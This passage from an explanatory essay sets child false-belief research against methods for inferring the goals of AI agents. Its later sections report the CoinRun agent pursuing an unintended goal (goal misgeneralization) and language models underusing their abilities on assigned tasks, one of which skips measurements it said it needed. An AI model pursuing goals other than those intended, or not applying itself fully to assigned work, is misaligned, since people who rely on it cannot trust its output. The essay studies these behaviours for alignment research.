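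The theory may also explain why toddlers help people. Children of 14 to 18 months will pick up something an adult has dropped and bring it back. On Roessler and Perner's account, the fact that it would be good for you to have your pen is a reason both for you to reach for it and for me to hand it to you. A toddler who understands why you are reaching already knows of a reason to help. If she thought of your reason as a desire and a belief inside you, she would need a further motive to help. The suggestion is attractive, though toddlers may also help because they enjoy joining in or want an adult's approval.

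Children who explain actions in this way can still take account of differences between individuals by treating them as facts about the situation. Getting wet is unpleasant for most people but may be pleasant for a frog. A hungry man who has just had a knee operation has a reason to go to the cafeteria, but we should not expect him to walk there.

A child who looks only at the facts cannot explain why Max goes to the drawer, because nothing about the situation makes the drawer the place to go. One might expect that at about four she gives up teleological explanation and starts to explain actions by beliefs and desires. Perner and Roessler think instead that she learns to apply teleological explanation from Max's perspective, in roughly these steps:

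1. She keeps track of the events that Max was in a position to see or hear about.
2. She leaves out his mother's moving the chocolate, because he wasn't there.
3. She asks what Max would have good reason to do *if* the chocolate were still in the drawer.
4. She expects him to do that.

They call this *teleology-in-perspective*. The question in step 3 is counterfactual, which means it is about what would be so if something were different.

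Perner, Priewasser and Roessler describe a game that tests another prediction of the theory. If children think of a goal as something that really is good, those who cannot yet handle differences of perspective should be puzzled by competition. They would have to think it good both that a player completes her stack of beads and that somebody stops her. On a common view, however, children understand desires well before they understand beliefs, so even 3-year-olds should understand that two players want different things.

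In each game, three children took turns to throw dice and collect beads, and the first to complete a stack won. The experimenters told them they could take beads from a common supply or from another player. Children who passed the false-belief task took beads from other players two and a half times as often as children who failed it. The theory predicts this difference, but the children who passed may simply have been better at working out how to win.

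### Sweets on the high shelf

If teleology-in-perspective is right, children who make a mistake in counterfactual reasoning should make the same mistake about what a misinformed person thinks. Earlier studies had found that 3- and 4-year-olds who did well on counterfactual questions also tended to do well on questions about belief, but many abilities improve together at that age. In *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether making the counterfactual question harder also made the belief question harder.

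Their first experiment involved 20 adults and 60 children aged 7 to 14. In the scenario, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf, which her tall son can reach but her small daughter can't. When either child gets hold of sweets, they take them to their own room. One day the son takes the sweets, ducking as he goes in and out of the kitchen. His mother sees him only from the corner of her eye and thinks he is her daughter. The experimenter asks where the mother thinks the sweets are. He also asks where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead of the son.

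The answer to both questions is that they are still on the high shelf, because the girl couldn't have reached them. The typical mistake was to say that they were in the girl's room. The participants also heard a story about nuts, a squirrel and a dwarf that worked in the same way, so each could give up to two correct answers of each kind. The average scores were:

| Age | What the mistaken person thinks | What would have happened |
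|---|---|---|
| **7–8** | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| **9–11** | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| **12–14** | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| **Adults** | 1.70 | 1.80 |

In an easier version, the sweets were at the bottom of the cupboard, where both children could reach them. The girl took them while wearing her brother's sweater, and the mother mistook her for him. The answer to both questions was then the boy's room, and participants could give it without remembering where the sweets had been. Every age group averaged at least 1.75 out of 2 on both questions.

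Across all 80 participants, the correlation between scores for the two kinds of question was 0.56, or 0.47 after allowing for age. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A second experiment used a simpler story with 85 children aged from just under 4 to 12. The correlation was 0.73, or 0.56 after allowing for age.

All the participants in the first experiment could easily say who the mother thought had been in the kitchen. So even the 7-year-olds knew that she was mistaken, but many of them could not work out what else she would think as a result. This is good evidence that people work out what a mistaken person thinks partly by asking what would be true if that person were right.

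It is weaker evidence against the belief-desire model. Someone who attributes to the mother the *belief* that her daughter came to the kitchen also has to work out what follows from that belief, and could forget the high shelf while doing so. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler argue that children who simply imagined being the mother would get the answer right, since she knows her daughter can't reach the shelf. But a child who forgets the shelf when answering a counterfactual question might also forget it when imagining being the mother.

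A different explanation is that children find it hard to ignore what they know to be true, which would affect both kinds of question. Rafetseder and Perner tested this in *Belief and Counterfactuality* (2018) with 65 children, mostly aged 3 to 6. In one story, Ben leaves blue footprints on a floor and goes out, and then Sarah leaves red ones. The children chose from four pictures to show what Ben thought the floor looked like, and what it would look like if Sarah had not walked on it in dirty shoes. The correct picture for both questions showed only blue footprints.

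If the children had gone wrong because they found it hard to ignore reality, they should have chosen the picture with both colours. They hardly ever chose it for the counterfactual question, and only sometimes for the question about Ben. Some chose the clean floor, which was neither how the floor was nor how Ben had left it. After allowing for age, the correlation between answers to the two questions was 0.51. So the temptation to report what is really there does not seem to be the whole explanation.

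The story about the sweets also raises a difficulty for teleology-in-perspective. To understand Max, a child only has to leave out an event that he missed. But the mother saw her son ducking in the kitchen and took him for her daughter. A child's record of what happened within her view would contain a boy, and leaving things out of it would not show that she took him for a girl. The child first has to know who the mother thought the boy was. The same problem arose with Henry, who took a rumble from a quarry for thunder.

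Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* contains a related objection, that teleology-in-perspective amounts to Davidson's account of explanation by reasons. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler accept that when someone acts in error, we explain what she did by what she believes or wants. But they think we can understand such an explanation only because we know what it would be for her to be right and have a good reason. Bittner had a similar idea when he called Henry's action a truncated version of sheltering from a real storm. Their theory gives his idea some support but includes the belief that he left out.

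### Toddlers and infants who seem to know too much

An experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues suggests that toddlers can take other people's mistakes into account, which they should not be able to do if children don't understand mistakes until they are about four. A man puts a toy in one of two boxes, somebody moves it to the other, and the man then tries to open the first box, which is now empty. 18-month-olds tend to get the toy for him from the other box if he was away when it was moved, but they help him open the empty box if he saw it being moved, according to Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* Buttelmann and colleagues conclude that toddlers can represent what the man believes.

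Beate Priewasser and colleagues interpret the experiment teleologically. One way to develop their interpretation is to say that a man who comes back to his toy needs it, so a toddler who knows where it is has a reason to get it. But if he was in the room when the toy was moved and still goes to the box it was moved from, he is probably not after the toy, and it is more helpful to open that box. This is plausible, but the toddler still has to treat a man who saw the toy move differently from one who did not. She could do this by tracking what he saw, without having the concept of belief.

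Experiments that don't require children to answer questions raise a similar problem at a younger age. Researchers record where infants look in anticipation, or how long they look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what they don't expect. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, notes that 15-month-olds in these experiments seemed to expect a person to look for an object where she falsely believed it to be, yet 3-year-olds fail when asked about Max. Airenti argues that the two kinds of test present children with different problems.

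Infants might also succeed by expecting a person to look for an object where that person last saw it. This rule requires no notion of belief, and infants could have learnt it by watching people search.

The early evidence has also been hard to replicate. Rafetseder and colleagues cite an article by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy and a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Development*, both from 2018, which reported severe difficulties. They take this to suggest that what infants do differs in kind from what children begin to do at about four.

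If infants who do well on these tests already understand false beliefs, we might expect them to do well on the standard tasks later. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* describes one study in which children's anticipatory looking at 18 months predicted how they did at age four on a task about a moved object, but not on a task about the contents of a box. This would make sense if the infants had learnt something about how people search for objects, rather than something general about belief.

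Peters (2021), in *Objectivity, perceptual constancy, and teleology in young children*, considers an objection to the idea that young children explain actions by objective facts. When 3-year-olds handle a sponge that looks like a rock, they tend to say either that it looks like a sponge or that it really is a rock. If they cannot fully separate how things seem from how they are, perhaps they don't think of anything as an objective fact, and so can't explain actions by such facts.

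Peters thinks this objection fails because a child can represent things as they are before she can think about the difference between appearance and reality. He appeals to *perceptual constancy*, the ability to see an object as keeping its size when its distance changes, or its colour when the light changes. A child who watches her father walk away sees him as staying the same size. She is keeping track of his size rather than her view of him, even if she has never thought about how things look. This seems to be enough for Perner and Roessler's theory, which only requires the child to take the chocolate to be in the cupboard.

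### What adults say

Adults know that people make mistakes, but they don't necessarily think about beliefs whenever they explain an action. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler present teleology as the way people of all ages ordinarily understand what others do. Perner and Frank Esken earlier gave the example of a baker, Bernhard, who gets up at 3 am because he has to have the bread ready by 7. This is a natural explanation, and it doesn't refer to Bernhard's beliefs.

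Critics reply that an explanation that doesn't mention a belief is short for one that does. If someone asks why a woman is running towards a train, we can answer, "Because that's the way to catch it." Critics point out that it would sound odd to add, "but she doesn't believe it is." They infer that anyone who gives the short answer has implicitly attributed that belief to the woman.

The oddness shows that the woman can be running to catch the train only if she believes that running is the way to catch it, but not that the speaker was thinking about her belief. It would be just as odd to say that a match lit because somebody struck it, but that there was no oxygen in the room. Yet people who explain why a match lit are not usually thinking about oxygen. This is what we should expect if, as Dancy suggests, belief is only an enabling condition.

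The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues have collected a large number of everyday explanations. They asked people why they or others had done various things, and sorted most of the answers about intentional actions into three groups:

- *Reason explanations* give what the agent had in mind in deciding to act, as in "Kim didn't vote because she thought none of the candidates was trustworthy."
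- *Causal history explanations* give the background to the agent's reasons, such as her character or upbringing, as in "He didn't vote because he's lazy."
- *Enabling factor explanations* say how the agent managed to do what she intended, as in "She worked through the night because she had a lot of coffee."

Five studies collected more than 6,000 explanations from over 700 people. On average, reason explanations made up 80% of the explanations people gave for their own actions and 60% of those they gave for other people's. Reason explanations were also the most common kind for puzzling actions.

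Critics of Perner and Roessler have used these figures to argue that people mostly explain actions by beliefs and desires. The figures seem to show this, but Malle counted an explanation as citing a belief even if it contained no word for one. He called "Jane called her husband because she thought she was late for dinner" a *marked* belief reason and "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner" an *unmarked* one, and counted both as reason explanations. People gave unmarked reasons more often than marked ones.

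Bittner could therefore cite the same studies. He would say that Jane's being late was her reason, and that people usually say so explicitly. Malle's counts cannot settle whether Bittner or Davidson is right, because Malle chose to classify statements of fact as statements of belief. If he had classified them differently, fewer of the 6,000 explanations would have counted as citing beliefs.

The studies are more informative about when people mention mental states. In six experiments, Malle and his colleagues found that people gave more reasons and less causal history when explaining their own actions than when explaining other people's. The reasons they gave for their own actions were more often beliefs and less often desires, and they were more likely to leave out words such as "I thought" or "I wanted".

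The last difference is easy to understand if people's reasons are normally facts as they see them. Jane considers the time rather than her beliefs about it, so she says, "I was late." Her neighbour may not know whether Jane was late, or may know that she wasn't. By saying "she thought she was late," the neighbour can explain the call without claiming that Jane was late. The word "thought" would then be useful mainly where the speaker and the agent might disagree, which is roughly where Bittner's account runs into difficulty.

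But critics also use the differences as evidence that people do not explain everyone's actions in the same way. If the facts that are Jane's reasons are public, her neighbour should be able to cite them as easily as Jane can. Malle and his colleagues tested whether observers explain actions differently because they know less about the person's situation. They compared explanations of strangers' actions with explanations of what close friends and other familiar people had done, and found that knowing someone well did not lead people to offer more reasons or less causal history.

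Motivation did make a difference. People asked to create a good impression of the person whose action they were explaining gave almost as many reasons as people give for their own actions. This suggests that people can often find a reason for what somebody else did but don't always bother to give it. Giving a reason for someone's action also makes them look sensible, unlike an explanation such as "he's lazy".

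Causal history explanations fit Bittner's account well. Laziness, stubbornness and a polite upbringing are qualities of the agent, and Malle, like Bittner, distinguishes them from the agent's reasons. A man who does not vote because he is lazy is not normally responding to his own laziness. The distinction fits Turner's account less well. Even if laziness and belief are both dispositions, people seem to use them differently. "He's lazy" helps explain why a man stays at home on many occasions, while "he thought the polls had closed" explains why he stayed at home on this one.

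### Other cultures

The children in Rafetseder and colleagues' experiments were middle-class and came from Austria and Britain, so Turner could reasonably ask whether people elsewhere explain actions in the same way. They might have no word for belief, or have one but seldom use it to explain what people do. Or they might be unable to recognise that someone is acting on a mistake, which would be far better evidence for Turner than a missing word.

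In *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972), the anthropologist Rodney Needham argued that some languages have no counterpart to the English verb "believe", and that the verb does not name a single inner state common to all human beings. This should make us cautious about translating what people say as reports of belief. But Needham was particularly interested in religious belief, and believing in a god may be quite unlike believing that the chocolate is in the drawer. People can also think about things for which they have no single word. English speakers, for example, can make plans for the day after tomorrow, although modern English has no ordinary word for it.

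In "Ethnopsychologies" (*Psychological Bulletin*, 1998), Angeline Lillard reviewed how people in different societies explain behaviour. She argued that what psychologists had described as everyday psychology was largely that of European Americans. People in other societies may put more weight on the situation, social relationships or spirits, and less on what goes on in an individual's mind.

This supports Turner's suspicion that the belief-desire model overstates how much people everywhere talk about minds. But someone who explains an action by the situation may still assume that the agent knew about the situation. Malle's participants also often left beliefs unmentioned, which doesn't show that they lacked the concept of belief. Counting only words for mental states might exaggerate the difference between two societies if people in one leave more unsaid.

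Anthropologists have described a more striking difference in a number of Pacific societies, where people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind and are reluctant to guess aloud. If asked why a neighbour did something, they may say that they don't know, or suggest asking him. In 2008 Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew attention to this view, which they called the "opacity of other minds".

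People can have views about what others think and still decline to talk about them. Many doctors won't discuss their patients at a dinner party, but they know who is ill. If guessing aloud is considered rude or presumptuous, this may be because people are tempted to do it. A fisherman who refuses to say what his rival thinks might still leave before dawn to keep his rival from finding out where he fishes. His secrecy would make little sense unless he understood that other people can be ignorant or mistaken.

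The false-belief task is useful here because a child predicts what someone will do and can answer by pointing. The 178-study meta-analysis found the same preschool change in various countries. In 2005 Tara Callaghan and colleagues reported that children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand began to pass the task between the ages of about three and five.

In 2013, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble published a very different result from Samoa. Most of the children did not pass until they were about eight, and some failed even later. Samoa is one of the places where anthropologists have reported a reluctance to talk about what others are thinking, so the delay may have something to do with how people talk. Children who seldom hear adults discuss what someone thought or got wrong have fewer chances to learn about it. But Callaghan's study also included Samoan children and found no such delay.

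The test itself may also be harder for some children than for others. An adult who asks where Max will look already knows the answer and wants the child to speculate about somebody's mistake. Children whose parents and teachers often ask such questions will find this less strange. A child who is not used to them might point to the chocolate because she thinks the adult wants to know where it is. Researchers could reduce this problem with tasks where children must hide something from a rival or correct a friend who has gone to the wrong place.

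If the delay in Samoa is real, it suggests that children learn to understand mistakes partly from the people around them, and that some societies teach this earlier than others. Turner could welcome that finding, but it would not show that what the children learn is specific to one culture, since those who pass the test at eight give the same answer about Max as those who pass at four. Stronger evidence for Turner would be a society whose adults expected Max to go straight to the cupboard.

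## Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour

Some programmers have used the belief-desire model as a design for software. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) program contains a database of statements it treats as true, a set of objectives, and plans for achieving them. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thought that an intention, unlike a desire, involves commitment. The program runs in a loop, checking for new events, listing the plans that might serve its objectives, committing to some of them, carrying out a step, and dropping whatever has failed or become impossible.

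Suppose such a program controls a delivery robot, which drives to the east door of an office building and finds it locked. An engineer checks the database and finds that the east door is listed as open. She can say that the robot went there because it had a parcel to deliver and wrongly believed the door was open, and this explanation describes the code. If she corrects the entry, the robot will choose another route. Bittner complained that nobody had explained how a belief could make anyone act, but here the engineer can explain it line by line. She may have more trouble finding the desire, because most BDI programs do not represent their goals explicitly.

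A system trained by *reinforcement learning* gives the engineer much less to look up. During training, the system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts a neural network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This produces a policy, stored as a large collection of unlabelled numbers. The engineer knows which reward she used, but she has to infer from the system's behaviour whether it now pursues that reward, something else, or nothing at all.

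The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can explain a system by its beliefs and desires without first finding them inside it. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. We predict what the system will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent", and we are justified in doing so when the predictions are useful. We can instead take the *physical stance* and predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics.

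*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its fall better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. The network merely reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

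### One policy, three explanations

The intentional stance does not determine which goals to attribute. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is serious. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. An observer who knows the policy has to find a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

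A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low and cleans the floor when its battery is full. At least three pairs of planner and reward produce exactly this behaviour:

| | Reward for what it actually does | Reward for doing the other thing | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational planner** | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| **Anti-rational planner** | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
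| **Fixed rule** | 0 | 0 | Docks when low and cleans when full, whatever the rewards |

Watching the vacuum cleaner for longer will not help us infer its goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than that of the two women with umbrellas. We could tell the women apart by a second choice once we assumed that both wanted to win their bets.

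Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not identify a person's real goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, all three pairs in the table are about as simple as possible, because a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. A realistic account of a person's goals would probably be longer, since it has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A realistic account has to treat this effect as a bias and include its strength for each good.

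Even if we found a realistic account, we could not use simplicity to distinguish it from its opposite. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and plans fairly well. We could say instead that it wants a dirty floor and plans as badly as it could, and this description would be only slightly longer. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments for their conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. But the point about opposites holds in any language that makes it easy to put a minus sign in front of an expression.

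The fixed rule is a purely dispositional explanation, since it describes what the vacuum cleaner does in each situation without mentioning anything it wants. This supports Turner less than it may seem to, because the rule is short only if the policy itself has a short program. The shortest program for a complicated policy might consult a map and search for a route to a target. We could call the whole program a fixed rule, but it would still contain something that worked like a belief and something that worked like a desire. The result shows that behaviour alone does not force us to attribute goals to an agent, but the agent may still have them.

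To choose among the explanations, we need assumptions about what the agent is likely to want and what would count as a reasonable way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The most common one is that the agent is rational apart from random slips. This excludes the anti-rational planner and the fixed rule, but we would then have to interpret every systematic mistake as a preference. For example, a man who loses at chess in the same way every week would seem to want to lose.

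People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgments often agree, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This offers Turner some support, since observers from different cultures could infer different goals from the same policy even if they agreed about everything the agent does.

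Another way to choose between explanations is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but he is playing very confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want Bob's money and think she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand. The two explanations attribute different beliefs and desires to Alice, but both predict that she calls.

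If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. This would work provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. In a BDI program, we can usually rely on the programmer to have named the variables correctly, but nobody has named the variables in a trained network or a human brain.

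### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They consider two families of explanation for a sequence of movements. A *device* follows a rule that takes it from its input to its next action, and an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional errors. If each family is equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | movements) = P(movements | agent) / [P(movements | agent) + P(movements | device)]

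They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be either an agent with any one of the balloons as its goal, or a device that reacted only to its last move and to what was in the square in front of it. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its movements were about 940 times more probable if it was an agent than if it was a device. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

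A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its movements better than a desire to avoid the walls. The hatchling turtles that crawl towards a lit road are a similar case.

Orseau and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about the vacuum cleaner by limiting the explanations they compare. They leave out agents that try to avoid balloons and agents that want to make exactly the movements they make. The choice of limits can change whether something looks like an agent or a device. For example, a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like an agent if agents could change their goals along the way, but like a device if agents had to keep the same goal.

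Orseau and colleagues also let the agent know the layout of the grid in these tests. If the triangle had headed efficiently for a place where it wrongly thought there was a balloon, it would have looked like a poor agent or a device. Their general method allows for an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings and learns about them, but the experiments don't include such an agent.

### How well a goal predicts what a mouse does

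MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure goal-directedness on a scale instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG(*π*) = max over *π′* of E [ Σ ( log *π′*(*D* | Pa) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

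Here *π* is the system's actual policy, and *D* is a decision with *n* options. "Pa" stands for the decision's *parents*, which directly influence it, such as what the system observes. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the actual policy does. The model policies *π′* represent agents with the supposed goal at every level of competence. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does.

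In their example, a mouse observes whether a piece of cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

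A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The score shows that the mouse's behaviour is strongly related to the cheese, but not whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance. This seems sensible, but it requires assuming that the mouse is not an anti-rational planner.

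The measure also depends on assumptions about the mouse's information. The model policies respond to the parents of the decision, so whoever draws up the causal model has to decide what the mouse observes. The policies also use the true probabilities of getting the cheese given those observations, so although the model mouse may choose poorly, it in effect has no false beliefs about what its observations mean.

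Suppose a mouse cannot see or smell the cheese but has learned that a lamp lights up on the side where the cheese is. The experimenter then rewires the lamp so that it always lights up on the other side. The mouse keeps running to the lamp and never gets any cheese. It scores 0.69 for goal-directedness towards the cheese, or −0.69 with the minus sign, the same score as a mouse that knows where the cheese is and hates it. If the experimenter makes the lamp light up at random, the score falls to 0. An ordinary observer would say in both cases that the mouse wants the cheese and is wrong about where it is.

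We could deal with this by calculating the model policies from the probabilities that held before the experimenter changed the wiring. The mouse would then get the full score for pursuing cheese. But we would be choosing a belief for the mouse in order to find its desire, and with enough freedom to choose, we could attribute almost any desire to it.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues look for the one that best predicts the behaviour. They tried this on a small grid with a cliff, where the goal region covered between one and four squares. For an optimal policy, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region, as it would if it wanted to reach only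 those squares.

This search needs limits too, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude goals about the system's own actions and consider only goals about other things, such as its position on the grid. They remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

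### Language models and wooden blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of finding the goal by stating it in the prompt. They ask how far a language model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it has been given. A model that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, and this would tell us nothing about its goals. Their measure is

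GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it manages 16.5 cm, then its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model can score 1 without doing the task perfectly, as long as it makes full use of its abilities.

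To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of the task separately. In their simulation, each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and measurements had random errors of about 10%. The model could measure a block any number of times. They first asked it to find the height of just one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The height of this builder's towers showed how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it could.

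They gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI four tasks, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 runs of each:

- *Information gathering* was to build the tallest tower of two blocks, after measuring them.
- *Cognitive effort* was to divide blocks of known height into two towers that were as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute* was to build those two towers. There was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear.
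- The *combined task* was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer text did not seem to be the main reason, though Everitt and colleagues checked this only for the Gemini models. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

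The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but they scored lower because they did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

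A low score is harder to interpret. A model that measures each block once may not be very committed to the tower, or it may have another goal, such as keeping its answer short, which developers sometimes train models to do. It may also wrongly "think" that one measurement is enough. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them. This counts against the false-belief explanation for that run, if what the model writes is a guide to what it does.

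*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with an examination of its network's internal activity. When its environment was changed in controlled ways, the agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but did worse on harder tasks and was influenced by irrelevant things that looked like goals. The study then tested whether information about the goal could be read from the network's activity before and after the agent reasoned about what to do.

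### The agent that ran past the coin

In these studies, the researchers either built in the goal or suggested candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that shows how a trained agent can surprise the people who chose its reward. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

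The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the goal they had intended did not. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for getting it by accident. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at staying alive.

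There are at least three ways to explain what the agent did:

- It has *another goal*, such as reaching the end of the level.
- It has a *false belief*. It wants the coin but takes it to be at the end of the level, as Max takes his chocolate to be in the drawer.
- It has a *disposition to go right*, avoiding whatever gets in its way, and no goal at all.

All three fit what it did in training, and all three predict that it will run to the right when somebody moves the coin. To distinguish them, we need levels in which they make different predictions:

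| | A coin it can recognise lies on the way | The only route to the right-hand end starts by going left | A signal it has learned to use shows that the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another goal** | Runs past | Goes left first | Ignores it |
| **False belief** | Takes the coin | Goes left first | Goes where the signal shows |
| **Disposition to go right** | Runs past | Goes right and gets stuck | Ignores it |

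The agent in the follow-up ran straight past the coin, which counts against the idea that it simply had a false belief about where the coin was. This does not rule out a false belief, because the agent may not have recognised the coin in an unfamiliar place. The signal would be a better test, but an agent that has only found coins at the end of the level has had no reason to learn to use a signal. Researchers would first have to train it in levels where the signal mattered, because otherwise its ignoring the signal would not be evidence about its goal.

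Langosco and colleagues found that "move right" explained the agent's behaviour better than "move to the wall". They describe moving right as the agent's objective, but it could equally be a disposition. The level that starts by going left would help distinguish the two, because an agent that wanted to get as far right as possible would accept the detour, while one that merely tended to go right would not.

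"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. It occurs only if the agent receives little reward and its movements look more like an agent's than a device's. The paper makes this comparison for a small grid world. For CoinRun, it proposes a goal that fits the agent's observed behaviour and says that other goals might fit as well.

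Another result makes it harder to say that the agent had a single goal. The network consisted of an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was coming. The actor had learned to go in a certain direction, but the critic had learned to value a certain place. If we had looked only at the critic, we might have attributed a goal to the agent that did not explain its movements.

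It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has a different goal or has made a mistake. In a different game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of cases. It may have learned to pursue yellow things, or it may have been looking for the line and mistaken the gem for it. With a person, we could settle this by asking her, or by seeing whether she was disappointed when she reached the gem.

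The three explanations of the CoinRun agent suggest different remedies. If it has another goal, we should change the training so that pursuing it no longer earns the reward. If it has a false belief, its goal is fine, and we should give it better information or teach it to recognise coins wherever they are. If it only has a disposition to go right, we could train it out of the habit, or use it only in levels where the habit works.

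In practice, one change may do all of this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere. Varied training stops rewarding the wrong goal, teaches the agent that coins can be in other places, and weakens the habit of running to the end, so we cannot tell from its success what was wrong with the original agent. Knowing what was wrong would matter to an engineer who could not retrain the agent and had to decide whether to put up a sign.

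## Testing whether an artificial agent has beliefs

If the CoinRun agent only had a tendency to run to the right, its behavior can be explained without mentioning beliefs. The same might be true of a much more capable system, if a long enough list of dispositions could describe it. To find out whether such systems have anything beyond these dispositions that deserves to be called a belief, researchers have looked inside trained networks and, more recently, trained false statements into them to see what changes.

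### The network that learned Othello

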